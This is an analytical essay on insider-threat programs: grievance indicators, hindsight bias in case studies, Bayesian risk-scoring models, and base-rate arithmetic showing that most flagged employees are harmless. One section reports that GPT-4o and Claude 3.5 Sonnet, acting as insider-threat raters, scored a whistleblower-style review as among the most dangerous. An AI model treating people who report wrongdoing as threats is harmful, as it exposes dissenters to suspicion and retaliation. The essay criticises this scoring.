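The more common a trait is in the general population, the less people can learn from finding it among offenders. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Most adults don't, so that share is suggestive even without a control group, although the sample is small. Resentment about work is so common that people can learn less from finding it among spies.

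### How hindsight affects the coding

The researchers who coded these cases knew how each one ended, as did most of the people they interviewed, and that knowledge can change what a remark seems to mean. Keeney and colleagues describe a support technician who emailed his employer that he had "no intention of taking ownership of modem troubleshooting" and would put very little effort into it. He later resigned, and several weeks after that he changed the company's administrative passwords and deleted its billing system. The email reads like a warning in a study of sabotage, but a manager who received it at the time would have seen only that the technician was surly, and most surly technicians never sabotage their employer's systems.

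Other messages from the same man were clearer warning signs. He told a coworker that he might end up "pummeling" the owner. Before the attack, he emailed a relative and a former coworker that he intended to harm the company. Those messages would worry a reasonable person who didn't know about the attack.

One of the study's main measures combines grievances with talk of causing harm. Keeney and colleagues report that 58% of the insiders had told others about "negative feelings, grievances, and/or an interest in causing harm." Someone who complained about a lost bonus counts the same as someone who talked about wrecking the servers. A more useful figure is that in 20% of cases, the insider made a direct threat to harm the organization or a person. All of these insiders told someone other than the target, and only one also threatened the target directly. This is a reasonable argument for asking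 coworkers to report threats, but not for asking them to report complaints.

Historical examples are even more prone to this problem. Shaw and Sellers apply the critical path to Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780. They list among his concerning behaviors a disgruntled letter to George Washington and a "petulant letter to Congress" in which he presented himself as a victim. Plenty of other officers in the Continental Army complained to Congress about rank and pay without changing sides, and Arnold's letter might have been remembered as an ordinary protest if he hadn't committed treason.

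Their third case is Aaron Alexis, who carried out the Washington Navy Yard shooting in 2013. They list his complaints of discrimination and racism among his stressors. Before the attack, Alexis had also shot out the tires of a car and told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. The tire shooting and the delusions would have alarmed anyone who knew about them. The discrimination complaints add hardly anything to those warning signs, but the table also lists them, and a reader who uses it as a guide may start to look for such complaints.

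Shaw and Sellers are aware of the danger of hindsight. They criticize reviews that find the "writing on the wall" after every disaster, and say that overlooked clues are rarely the whole explanation. They also say that the science of security risk is in its infancy and that its ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established." They recommend looking for several factors that build up over time, which helps because few people match every step. But if hindsight affects how researchers code each step, adding more steps won't remove the problem. A coder who already knows that someone was a traitor can read petulance, isolation and poor judgment into the same few incidents.

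### Personal resentment and objection to policy

Very little of this evidence concerns dissent. In the study by Keeney and colleagues, only 12% of incidents, about six of 49, were meant to address dissatisfaction with company policies. Dissatisfaction with the company's culture was involved in 12%, and 41% were meant to address a grievance or issue the insider held. These categories overlap, since 57% of the insiders had more than one motive. "Company policies" could include vacation rules as well as unsafe products, so fewer than six saboteurs may have objected to what their company was doing to other people.

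The typical saboteur in these files was a man in a technical job who had lost something of his own, such as his position, pay or standing. In the language of insider-risk programs, he had a grievance and was usually disgruntled, but he was seldom a dissenter. The study is therefore a poor basis for treating statements about policy as indicators, even though they often appear on the same lists as personal resentment.

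The study by Keeney and colleagues also doesn't show that dissenters are harmless, because it excluded cases in which the insider mainly wanted to steal information. That probably removed the offenders most likely to act from conviction, people who copy documents to publish them. An insider-threat program at an agency that fears leaks can fairly reply that a study of deleted databases is irrelevant to its problem.

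Herbig treats leaking as one of five types of espionage and discusses eight leakers, including Manning and Edward Snowden. But her data don't give a clean count of people who acted out of opposition to a policy. The main motives she lists include money, divided loyalties, disgruntlement, ingratiation, coercion, thrills and recognition. Objection to a policy isn't among them, so spies who acted on their beliefs tend to fall under divided loyalties. That category also includes people with strong ties to another country, whose opinion of American policy may have been irrelevant. The 22% figure doesn't show how many of these offenders had openly criticized the government before they broke the law, which is the number that would matter for an indicator based on open criticism.

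The makeup of the sample also depends on what the authorities choose to treat as espionage. In the earliest group, 94% of offenders committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which is passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. The share was 95% in the next group but only 78% among those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig attributes the drop to the authorities increasingly treating leaks, illegal exports and similar offenses as espionage. As prosecutors bring more cases against leakers, more people with strong views on policy enter the data, and beliefs will look like a stronger warning sign even if employees' behavior hasn't changed.

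The case of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, shows how a political belief can be recast as a personal problem. She was outraged by US policy toward Nicaragua and Cuba. Shaw reports an investigator's suggestion that her outrage stemmed from her childhood, because her father had bullied the family and her private writings equated American policy with his behavior. That may be true of Montes, but many Americans with kind fathers opposed the same policies. An analyst who expects political anger to have a private cause can usually find one, because many people have had a painful episode in their lives.

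A dissenter's history can also fit the critical path without any such speculation. Shaw lists "going around supervisors" as an example of a rule violation, along with misuse of company credit cards and false timecards. He counts ties to a political interest group whose aims conflict with the employer's as a risky affiliation. Suppose that the engineer at the chemical plant, who only wants the valves replaced, takes her test results past her manager to the head of safety. Her manager gives her a poor review, which is a stressor. She argues with him, which is a concerning behavior, and the plant suspends her without looking into the valves, which is a problematic organizational response. She now matches most of the path.

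Shaw would probably object that she lacks the predispositions, and that a competent analyst would notice. He might be right, since he tells practitioners to look at how factors accumulate in a particular person. But predispositions are the hardest part of the model for an employer to check. They include extreme sensitivity to criticism, chronic grudges and a chronic sense of mistreatment, all of which a manager in a dispute with an employee would find hard to judge fairly.

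### Comparison groups, and the case for using offender data anyway

A few researchers have tried to compare offenders with other people. Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013), in *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*, developed one scale to measure negative feeling in written messages and another to measure insider risk. They tested the scales on a random sample of email from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and on writing by known insiders, disgruntled employees, and people who were angry, anxious, depressed or suicidal. This design is better than studying only offenders because it measures anger and insider risk separately and can be used to examine how they are related.

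Including disgruntled employees as a separate group is especially useful because the main difficulty for a program is distinguishing them from people who commit insider acts. Shaw now argues that anger, blame and a sense of victimhood are stronger in people who commit these acts than in other unhappy employees. If that holds up, the strength of someone's resentment matters more than its existence, and programs could ignore most ordinary complaints. This might not help every dissenter, though. A whistleblower whose employer has retaliated against her is likely to write with considerable anger and blame, and may well be a victim. Enron is also an odd source of ordinary office email, since some of its executives were committing fraud.

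Shaw and a colleague later ran a pilot test of the critical path. The average scores were 14.8 for employees with no known problem, 27.0 for people referred for investigation, and 51.7 for known offenders from old files. The scores rise in the expected order, which is encouraging for the model. But a closed investigation usually leaves a much thicker file than an uneventful career does, which gives the scorer more to find. The pilot also tested all the factors together, so it can't show what grievance adds.

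*Sentiment Analysis Research*, a note from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, reports that mature insider-threat programs don't look for "general disgruntlement" because it isn't specific enough for their needs. But most published indicator lists include something very like it for coworkers to report.

Defenders of the offender studies reply that better data may not exist. Band and colleagues point out that espionage is too rare for researchers to sample randomly. An agency could follow 10,000 employees for ten years and find no spies. Gardner and colleagues add that information about people who might or might not commit an attack is personal and hard to obtain. They have considered surveys, synthetic data and anonymized records, and regard collecting proven incidents as one of the most reliable methods available. On this view, a program has to act on what is known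 about past cases, because waiting for perfect evidence would mean ignoring a real danger.

Case files without a control group are enough to justify some precautions. Employers should disable a fired administrator's passwords, for example, because doing so takes little effort and hurts no one. Managers can also learn from case files that a humiliating dismissal is dangerous, or that someone who announces a plan to harm the company may mean it. Case files are weaker support for treating a complaint as a reason to open someone's records, because this harms everyone who complains but poses no threat.

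Insider attacks are rare, but researchers could still study them with a method used for rare diseases. Medical researchers compare known patients with similar people who stayed healthy, which doesn't require waiting for new cases. Band and colleagues asked in 2006 for data on the base rates of insider risk factors, and 17 years later Shaw was still studying how common the factors are and how much weight each deserves. About 29 of the 49 saboteurs had already left their organizations. A natural comparison would be other technical staff who left the same employers in the same years, under similar circumstances, and never came back to do damage.

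## How complaints are collected and turned into risk scores

Some insider-risk programs combine observations from managers and coworkers with data from software to give each employee a score, so that an analyst can rank thousands of people and review the highest-scoring first. The score needs simple inputs, such as a yes or no, a category or a number, and converting a complaint into one of these tends to leave out the reasons behind it.

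Suppose the engineer who objected to the chemical plant's old relief valves at the staff meeting repeats her objection to her manager and in messages to colleagues. Her objection could reach the program through a coworker, the personnel system or software that scans messages.

### Reports, personnel records and keyword matches

A coworker who reports the engineer will probably pass on an impression, such as that she was furious with management, and may leave out the valve tests that made her furious. Software may then determine how soon anyone looks at the report. Carnegie Mellon University's *Applying Text Analytics to Insider Threat Detection* (2020), a set of slides, suggests using software to label tips by priority, so that urgent ones stand out from a large volume. This makes sense for an office with more tips than its staff can handle. But the software ranks tips by their wording, so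 an alarmed coworker's report could be read before a calm colleague's account of the same meeting.

The personnel system loses different information. If the manager thinks the engineer is obstructive and gives her a poor rating, the system stores the rating, its date and perhaps a few lines of the manager's explanation. If she contests the rating, it may take months to establish whether she was right, but an insider-threat program can import the rating in the meantime.

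Commercial products can automate the import. Microsoft Purview, a suite of tools for managing and protecting company data, has a connector that brings in resignations, demotions and poor performance reviews from a personnel system. An employer can set a policy that starts scoring an employee's file activity after one of these events. Microsoft calls the people covered by this kind of policy "risky users" and used to call them "disgruntled users." A poor review doesn't raise an alert by itself, because an alert also requires activity such as a large download. But two engineers who copy the same test results to a USB drive may be treated differently if one of them annoyed her manager and got a poor review.

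Messages are the third source. The simplest software looks for keywords, so the word "killed" can flag a message such as "if we restart with these valves, someone will get killed." An analyst who opens the message will immediately see that it is a safety warning. It is more likely to be mistaken for a threat if the match only adds points to a score, because then nobody may read the message until the score is high enough to make the reader suspicious.

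### Software that analyzes tone

More ambitious tools go beyond keywords and infer a writer's emotions or personality from their choice of words. Security specialists call this psycholinguistic analysis, and CISA's 2020 guide lists it among the tools an insider-threat program can use. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI material in the guide's 2026 revision covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people but does not assess AI's role in insider incidents more broadly.

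INSA, a trade group for the intelligence and national security industry, has proposed using these tools widely. Its paper *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* recommends software that follows an employee's communications "across social media and other platforms" to find stressful life events and analyze sentiment. SecurityWeek called this the more radical part of the plan because it is meant to catch stress that starts outside work, such as a divorce, a financial loss or an illness in the family. The hope is that an employer could notice a struggling employee early. Some employees would welcome help, but others would object to their employer learning about a divorce from software that reads their posts.

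Carnegie Mellon University's slides describe two ways to monitor disgruntlement by sentiment. An employer can look for swings across the whole workforce or a group, or for differences between individuals. The choice matters greatly to a dissenter. If a department's mood drops in the week after managers cancel a valve replacement, an employer monitoring the group learns something about that decision, while software that scores each person separately treats the same messages as information about the people who wrote them. The slides also suggest scanning public forums for damaging statements by employees, which would include a post saying that a plant ignores its own safety tests, especially if it were true.

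The research behind these tools is weak. In *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?*, Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2024) reviewed 82 papers, most of them from computer science. Many used personality traits as predictors without explaining why those traits should lead to insider attacks, partly because it was convenient: ready-made software could produce the traits, and CERT's popular test datasets already included them. Some papers measured personality with surveys and others by mining email or social media, so it is hard to tell whether they measured the same thing. Ruohonen and Saddiqa warn of "potentially dangerous false positives," and add that a person whom software wrongly labels psychopathic may stop trusting the organization.

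In Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA preparing guide on insider threat* (2024), federal officials describe AI as valuable for monitoring employee data but say that human investigators must assess things like intent. This is a sensible safeguard, but investigators know that the software has already flagged the employee, and the score may influence how they read an ambiguous message.

### A scoring model built from managers' observations

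The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, produced one of the best-documented scoring models. In *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (2010), Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues argued that managers usually notice worrying behavior well before an attack but have nowhere to record it unless it is bad enough for formal discipline. They proposed that managers record twelve kinds of behavior through the year. A computer model would turn the entries into a level of risk, and the organization would monitor people more closely as their risk rose.

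Each of the twelve indicators is true if a manager has seen the behavior in a form severe enough to cause concern, and false otherwise. Two human resources experts at the laboratory estimated how common each indicator was and how much it should count toward insider risk when it appeared alone. Their first estimates of frequency seemed too high, so Greitzer and colleagues instead asked the experts how many cases a year they would expect among about 4,000 employees.

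| Indicator | Expected share of staff in a year | Cases among 4,000 staff | Weight when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgruntlement | 2.5% | 100 | 0.40 |
| Disregard for authority | 7.5% | 300 | 0.34 |
| Disengagement | 4.0% | 160 | 0.31 |
| Not accepting feedback | 6.0% | 240 | 0.28 |
| Anger management issues | 1.9% | 76 | 0.26 |
| Stress | 3.0% | 120 | 0.20 |
| Self-centeredness | 10.0% | 400 | 0.18 |
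| Poor performance | 2.0% | 80 | 0.16 |
| Personal issues | 8.0% | 320 | 0.14 |
| Confrontational behavior | 6.3% | 252 | 0.12 |
| Lack of dependability | 3.8% | 152 | 0.06 |
| Absenteeism | 1.0% | 40 | 0.06 |

Disgruntlement has the highest weight, 0.40. This is the experts' opinion of how much disgruntlement should worry an employer compared with the other indicators. It doesn't mean that a disgruntled employee has a 40% chance of attacking the laboratory.

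The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. All twelve indicators feed into one variable for risk, whose table needs an entry for each of the 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of true and false. That is too many for anyone to judge, so Greitzer and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which an employee showed between zero and five indicators, and the two experts rated the risk in each. An algorithm used those ratings to fill in the table.

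The network can also score employees whose records are incomplete. If nobody has noted whether an employee is disgruntled, her score is a weighted average of the risk she would have if she were (weight 0.025) and the risk she would have if she weren't (weight 0.975). An employee whose managers have written nothing about her therefore gets a low score, but not zero.

The definitions are narrower than many entries on the official indicator lists. Disgruntlement means lasting discontent with one's own position, for example over pay or a missed promotion, so an engineer who is happy in her job but thinks the valves are dangerous shouldn't count as disgruntled. Her manager could more easily apply the next entries in the table to her. Disregard for authority covers an employee who "disregards rules, authority or policies," and he may think this describes her after she takes her test results to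 his superiors. If he criticizes her for it and she argues back, he could also record that she doesn't accept feedback, and the form has no place to record whether the criticism was fair.

One of the test cases shows how little evidence can lead to a high score. Adam, an invented employee, badly wanted a one-year assignment elsewhere and didn't get it. His manager saw that he stayed angry and held a grudge, and noted this in his personnel folder. The manager later "received word of" Adam breaking company rules, possibly in defiance of management. That report is secondhand, and Adam has done nothing suspicious on a computer. His record shows disgruntlement, anger management issues and disregard for authority. Of the 24 cases in the main test, the one with those three indicators got the highest average score, 89.2 on a scale that ran from 1 to the mid-90s, and the raters agreed about it more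 closely than about any other case.

### What the test of the model measured

Greitzer and colleagues tested the model against people's opinions of imaginary employees. Ten staff at the laboratory, nine from human resources and one line manager, sorted the 24 cases from "no concern" to "highest concern." The model's predictions accounted for about 60% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.598). Counting the indicators accounted for only 25%, so the staff thought some indicators mattered more than others.

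Greitzer and colleagues tested the model by leaving out each of the ten raters in turn, training it on the other nine raters' scores, and predicting the scores of the one left out. All ten had scored the same 24 cases, so the model had already been trained on nine people's scores for every case it had to predict. The R² of 0.598 therefore shows that ten colleagues at one laboratory have fairly similar views. It gives little indication of how well the model would handle a new combination of indicators, and it doesn't measure how well the model predicts who will attack.

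The raters sometimes disagreed sharply. For an employee who was withdrawn and under stress, two gave scores of 1 and 2, and two others gave 73 and 74. One rater ranked disengagement as the most important of the twelve indicators, and another ranked it last. The published data also list two cases with the same indicators, disgruntlement and disregard for authority, but average scores of 65.8 and 16.9. This is probably a misprint. If it isn't, the raters were responding to the short stories that came with the cases, which weren't part of the model's input.

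The most consequential finding is a gap in the model's predictions. Every case above the gap had at least one of the five indicators at the top of the table, and every case below it had none. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that the gap might serve as a natural threshold for monitoring someone more closely. A single entry for disgruntlement would be enough to meet it. But the experts' scores didn't have this gap. The experts rated disgruntlement alone at 49.1 on average, in the middle of the scale, and their individual scores ranged from 22 to 84.

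Greitzer and colleagues did not test whether the experts' opinions predict real threats, and they say the tool needs more validation before anyone uses it. They want the score to inform a team's decision and never to be the only reason for a sanction. They also argue that the model is fairer than leaving each manager to decide, because it treats the same record the same way every time. That is an advantage over a manager who goes easy on friends, but a manager who dislikes an employee's opinions still chooses which boxes to tick before the model scores the record.

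Monitoring can also cause the behavior the model scores. Greitzer and colleagues cite research in which employees who resented surveillance became less committed and sometimes retaliated. The engineer might withdraw once she suspects someone is reading her messages, and that disengagement would raise her score.

### A longer list of indicators, with the same kind of test

Nine years later, *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (2019), by Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, used a much larger catalog of 271 factors about individuals and 49 about organizations. It lists "Disgruntlement" and "Overly Critical" among the behaviors that come before an attack, and "Rejects Criticism" and "Rebellious-Nonconforming" among the personality traits. The organizational factors, such as a poor response to a problem, put some of the responsibility on employers, as the critical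 path does. But this part of the research left out protective factors, which lower a person's risk, so an engineer's 15 years of careful work would not offset an entry for being overly critical.

The raters this time were thirteen specialists from at least five organizations, each with more than five years' experience in insider threat or a related field. They rated 202 of the indicators, and seven of them then ranked 45 invented cases each. The sum of the ratings of the indicators in a case accounted for 48% of the variation in the rankings. Counting the indicators in each category, with a separate weight for each category, accounted for 54%.

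The weights reflect the specialists' greater concern with technical evidence. Unusual patterns of data transfer had a weight of 0.33 and major security violations 0.31. Attitude had a weight of 0.23, the same as suspicious patterns of data access, so an employee's attitude moved a case up the ranking about as much as evidence that she was opening unusual files. Disloyalty had a weight of 0.21, and radical beliefs had a weight of zero.

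Using experienced specialists makes the result more relevant to how programs work, but specialists, like personnel staff, can share a mistaken belief about attitude. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 study that expert judgment is a substitute for real outcomes and that the models need testing on real data.

### Predicting misconduct from a survey

Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues tried to predict behavior rather than expert opinion in *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats* (2013). They started with 83 variables from earlier research and kept those that seemed most useful and that an employer could measure. Their network combines personality, stress, hostility, job satisfaction and technical ability into a "degree of interest" score, which is the relative risk that a person will carry out an insider attack. Low job satisfaction raises the score.

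To check the network, Axelrad and colleagues paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to answer 112 questions. Removing careless responses left 486 participants. The survey couldn't measure the degree of interest, so they didn't test that score. They tested how well the network predicted two kinds of counterproductive behavior. One was bad behavior toward other people, such as publicly embarrassing someone at work. The other was behavior against the organization, which ranged from taking a long break to discussing confidential information with an unauthorized person.

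Axelrad and colleagues expected participants to lie about their own behavior, so they asked what proportion of people at work were likely to do each thing. They relied on the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people behave as we do. On this reasoning, someone who steals from work will guess that many colleagues steal too.

This is a clever way around dishonest answers, but it works badly for an honest person in a bad workplace. An employee who has watched her colleagues falsify safety records will truthfully say that many people at work break the rules, and the survey would count her answer as a sign of her own misconduct. Axelrad and colleagues mention in general terms that answering for others is a limitation, and whistleblowers are probably among the people it affects most.

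The final network's predictions were also only modestly accurate. It assigned each participant one of five levels for each kind of behavior, and was wrong for 65% of participants on behavior toward people and 62% on behavior toward the organization. Axelrad and colleagues compare this with the 80% error rate of random guessing. That comparison makes the network look better than it is, because none of the 486 participants was in the lowest level for behavior toward people. At least a quarter of them must therefore have been in the most common of the other four levels, so always guessing that level would be wrong at most 75% of the time, and possibly much less. The network may still have learned something real about how unhappy people describe their workplaces.

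### Language models as raters

Large language models can score text without anyone building a list of indicators first. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, Gelman and Hastings (2025) tested two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 385 real reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously, and 385 that Claude had written for the study. They chose the real reviews at random from those containing words such as "toxic," "corrupt," "fraud" and "pay," so the sample leaned toward people with complaints.

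Each model was instructed to act as an insider-threat analyst and score the "insider threat sentiment" of a review from 0, completely negative, to 1, completely positive. This puts unhappy reviews and threatening ones on the same scale, so a furious review by a harmless person can only score toward the dangerous end.

One human expert also scored the real reviews, using criteria that the models didn't have. Lower scores meant higher risk. Revenge and a clear intent to do harm scored between 0 and 0.2, and explicit objections to "policy or managerial malfeasance" scored between 0.2 and 0.4, which counted as high risk. Specific criticism was medium risk and vague criticism was low risk. These criteria penalize whistleblowers, because a report of wrongdoing has to be specific to be useful.

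The models' scores for the real reviews differed from the expert's by about 0.25 on average. This is more than the width of a risk band, so a typical disagreement was enough to move a review from medium risk to high or low. The average reflects corrections that Gelman and Hastings had made to several of the expert's scores, including some errors they found by looking at the largest disagreements. Checking the expert's scores only where the models disagreed tends to make the agreement look better.

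The largest remaining disagreement was about money. A software developer who wanted a more challenging job wrote that the company paid very well, but that "there's no amount of money that is 'enough' to me." The expert scored this at 0.12 and called the developer a critical insider threat risk. GPT-4o gave it 0.75 (low risk) and Claude gave it 0.85 (nominal risk). Gelman and Hastings regarded the models' scores as a concern, and those scores count as errors when the expert is the standard. But they seem more sensible than the expert's score, because the developer was probably saying that good pay couldn't make up for dull work.

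The models' scores were much closer to the intended scores of the invented reviews, with an average difference of 0.09. But Claude had written each of those reviews to match a given score, so the test mainly showed that the two models can detect the tone Claude intended.

One of the invented reviews is more worrying for dissenters. Its writer complains that managers manipulated data to hide problems and forced staff to mislead stakeholders, and that people were burning out. GPT-4o scored it at 0.10 and Claude at 0.15, both of which would fall in the expert's most dangerous band, along with threats of revenge. Claude's explanation was that the employer's ethical failings and the pressure on staff "could motivate malicious insider actions." Someone who reports misconduct becomes a suspect because the misconduct might have upset them, although a compliance officer reading the same review would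 want to investigate the managers.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now several generations old, and current models would probably understand these reviews better. But even a better model couldn't tell from an anonymous review whether the reviewer later stole anything, and Gelman and Hastings had no way to find out either.

### What the scores measure

None of these studies compared a score with what real employees later did. The studies of the 2010 and 2019 models measured how well the scores matched the judgments of personnel staff and security specialists. Axelrad and colleagues measured how people with different personalities and moods describe their coworkers. The language models' scores reflect how negative a piece of writing sounds and whatever the models associate with insider threats. An employer could use some of this information, for example to find a team in conflict with its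 manager, but a high score doesn't show that the person is dangerous.

In 2010, Greitzer and colleagues described a study that would test whether the scores predict harm. An organization would collect the indicators for several years without using them, record who did harm, and then compare those records with the scores. The scores would have to go unused because an organization that watches high scorers more closely will catch more of their minor violations, which will seem to confirm the predictions. The study would need a very large workforce and an employer willing to leave warnings unread.

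Without results like these, developers can improve a model only by making it match its raters' judgments more closely. This may help if the raters judge danger well, but if they tend to mistake defiance for danger, the model will flag dissenters more reliably.

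## How many harmless employees a grievance indicator flags

An insider-risk program could use its own records to measure how often a flag is right. It would have to count the alerts, the cases opened, the cases in which it confirmed a threat, and the flagged people who had complained about something beforehand. US agencies have published a few of these counts, but they don't count dissenters separately. The rest has to be calculated, and the calculation shows that when harm is rare, almost everyone flagged for seeming disgruntled is harmless.

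### What agencies publish about their cases

The Defense Contract Management Agency has released one of the few totals for a whole program. Sullivan (2019), who managed the program, reported in *Understanding the insider threat program's mission* that it had received 292 reports of suspicious behavior since July 2016, in a workforce of more than 12,000. Some reports identified threats that needed action. Many others turned out not to be credible threats, and the program closed them or passed them to managers. Sullivan doesn't give a number for either group or say how many reports began with a complaint.

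The total is about eight reports a year for every 1,000 staff. Far more than eight people in 1,000 probably seem resentful to somebody at work over a year, so most of the agency's disgruntled employees were apparently never reported. Coworkers filter out a lot of ordinary unhappiness before it reaches an analyst, which doesn't happen when software checks every personnel file or message.

DCSA processes more than 4,600 insider threat reports a year across the Pentagon, but its fact sheet doesn't give their outcomes (DCSA, 2025). According to *DCSA Director* (Joyce, 2025), the agency also received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in a year, mostly approaches by foreigners to defense contractors, and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, or roughly one in ten. This gives some idea of how much a security office discards at the first look, although the serious reports weren't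 necessarily confirmed and few of them are likely to involve a grievance.

In an internal review, the Department of Homeland Security found 35 allegations of domestic violent extremism among its staff but substantiated only five, Government Executive (2022) reported. The employees named in the other 30 were not necessarily harmless, since an investigator may fail to prove a true allegation. The reviewers also warned, in a passage quoted by HSToday, that the department might have undercounted both allegations and investigations because it tracked them poorly.

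The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) examined 215 incidents from five parts of the department and found that 200 of them (93%) met at least one threshold for reporting someone to the Pentagon's central insider-threat office. The 93% doesn't measure how many of these people were threats, because a person can meet a threshold without being a threat. One threshold covers any behavior that casts doubt on someone's judgment or reliability. The incidents also weren't a statistical sample, so the percentage can't be generalized to other incidents. The Navy had decided not to report one person because the criminal charges had been dismissed and no further bad behavior had followed, but the auditors said it should have reported the person anyway.

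The auditors' main finding was that 85 of the 200 incidents had gone unreported. One involved a Defense Logistics Agency employee whose personality and performance had changed drastically, who was hostile to colleagues, and who wrote senior managers a letter idealizing Edward Snowden. The hostility and the change might justify a closer look even without the letter, but the audit doesn't record whether this person had done or planned anything harmful. The auditors criticized missed and late reports but made no finding about people whom the Pentagon had wrongly treated as threats, so an office that wants to do well in the next audit has a reason to report more people.

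Staff in some insider-threat programs don't know how their cases ended. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) found four referrals on which the center had received no response from the local groups handling them. Staff sometimes followed up by phone or email but kept no record. Nobody had prepared the program's required annual reports for 2018, 2019 or 2020. The department removed the total number of referrals from the public version of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether four is a large share. Even less is public about the FBI's program. C4ISRNET's *DOJ sort of releases FBI insider threat audit* (2017) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general published eight recommendations but kept the findings secret, including any figures on how many threats the FBI had detected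 or stopped.

No one has publicly measured how often programs catch lawful dissent. Even a good count of confirmed cases would need careful reading, because researchers don't always separate dissenters from offenders. In *Insight into Insiders and IT*, Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018) note that existing classification schemes put whistleblowers under malicious insiders. They do the same in their own scheme but take no side on the ethics. A program that also did this could investigate someone who disclosed wrongdoing to the press and record the case as a success.

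The absence of attacks doesn't show that an insider-threat program works, because insider threat is "a low base rate event," as Allen, Parsons and colleagues point out in *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*. For example, if one employee in 1,000 does harm in a year, a firm with 500 staff has a 61% chance of a year without harm, even if its program does nothing. Allen and colleagues suggest measuring whether a program improves the risk indicators instead. This would be a poor test where complaints are an indicator, since the number of complaints falls both when managers fix problems and when employees become afraid to mention them.

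### Calculating the share of flags that are right

An indicator's positive predictive value depends on three numbers:

- *b*, the base rate, or share of the workforce that will do harm in the period
- *s*, the share of those offenders who show the indicator
- *f*, the share of harmless employees who show it

The formula is:

**Positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)**

The fraction divides the share of the workforce who both offend and have the indicator by the share of everyone who has the indicator, including harmless employees.

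Suppose an employer has 2,000 staff, two of whom will do harm. Suppose also that coworkers see 57% of offenders as disgruntled, as in the sabotage cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, and 15% of harmless employees. The 15% is an assumption, not a survey result.

On average across many employers like this one, 1.14 of the two offenders and about 300 of the 1,998 harmless employees seem disgruntled. The positive predictive value is 1.14 divided by 300.84, or just under 0.4%, so the employer flags about 263 harmless people for each offender it flags.

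In this example, a disgruntled employee is 3.8 times as likely to be an offender as an employee picked at random. But only one in 1,000 employees is an offender, so a disgruntled employee's chance of being one is still only 3.8 in 1,000.

Nearly all flags are wrong under a range of assumptions. If only 5% of harmless employees seem disgruntled, the share of flags that are right rises to 1.1%, and if 30% do, it falls to 0.2%. Even if both offenders seemed disgruntled, the share would be only 0.7%, because the 300 harmless people would still be flagged. For half of the flags to be right, no more than about one harmless employee in 1,750 could seem disgruntled, which is hard to imagine in a real workplace.

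The base rate matters more, and employers know the least about it. Keeney and colleagues explain that companies often don't report insider attacks because the damage was too small to prosecute, the evidence was weak, or they feared bad publicity. Surveys that ask how many companies had an attack don't show how many employees carried one out. Even if the true rate is ten times the one assumed here, with 20 future offenders among the 2,000 staff, 3.7% of the employees flagged would be future offenders, which is 26 harmless people for each offender. If the rate is one in 10,000, the employer would flag more than 2,600 harmless people for each offender.

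The same method gives a rough estimate of how many dissenters are flagged. Suppose that 100 of the harmless employees openly criticize what the organization does, and that half of them seem disgruntled to their coworkers. The employer then flags 50 critics, or about 44 for each offender. Critics make up 5% of the staff but 17% of those flagged. An open critic has a 50% chance of being flagged, compared with 13% for other harmless employees. If only a quarter of the critics seem disgruntled, the employer flags 22 for each offender. A calm manner would therefore protect some critics, but far from all.

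These figures are for one indicator, and the U.S. Marine Corps counts roughly 130. If each applied to just 1% of harmless employees, independently of the others, 73% of all harmless employees would show at least one and 37% would show two or more. Real indicators tend to cluster, since a single dispute can produce several, so more than the remaining 27% would show none.

### Adding a second indicator

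Defenders of these programs can fairly object that competent analysts act on disgruntlement only when it is combined with other signs, such as when a resentful employee has also started copying large numbers of files. Suppose that 50% of offenders and 0.5% of harmless employees copy files unusually. The table applies these rates to the same 2,000 staff and assumes that disgruntled offenders are as likely to do so as other offenders.

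| Who the employer flags | Offenders flagged, out of 2 | Harmless staff flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who seems disgruntled | 1.14 | 300 | 0.4% |
| Anyone who copies files unusually | 1.00 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Only people who do both, if 0.5% of harmless disgruntled staff copy files | 0.57 | 1.5 | 27.6% |
| Only people who do both, if 2% of harmless disgruntled staff copy files | 0.57 | 6 | 8.7% |

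Copying files is a much better indicator than disgruntlement, even though slightly fewer offenders show it, because hardly any harmless employees do. Requiring both signs, as in the third row, appears to help a great deal, because the share of correct flags triples and an analyst has only about two people to look at. But the employer then misses nearly three-quarters of offenders, including those who copy files but seem content.

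The third row is right only if harmless disgruntled employees copy files no more often than their contented colleagues, which there is good reason to doubt. Unhappy employees may be about to leave and want samples of their work. Someone in a dispute with a manager may save emails in case she needs them later. The engineer at the chemical plant has a particularly good reason to copy the valve test results, because she expects someone to deny they exist.

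If 2% of harmless disgruntled employees copy files, as in the fourth row, adding disgruntlement to copying no longer helps identify offenders. Of the employees flagged by both indicators, 8.7% are offenders, slightly less than for copying alone. If the copying rate among all harmless staff stays at 0.5%, employees who copy files and seem content are slightly more likely to be offenders, at 9.7%. The break-even copying rate among harmless disgruntled employees is 1.9%. Above that, an analyst who gives priority to disgruntled copiers starts with the people less likely to be offenders.

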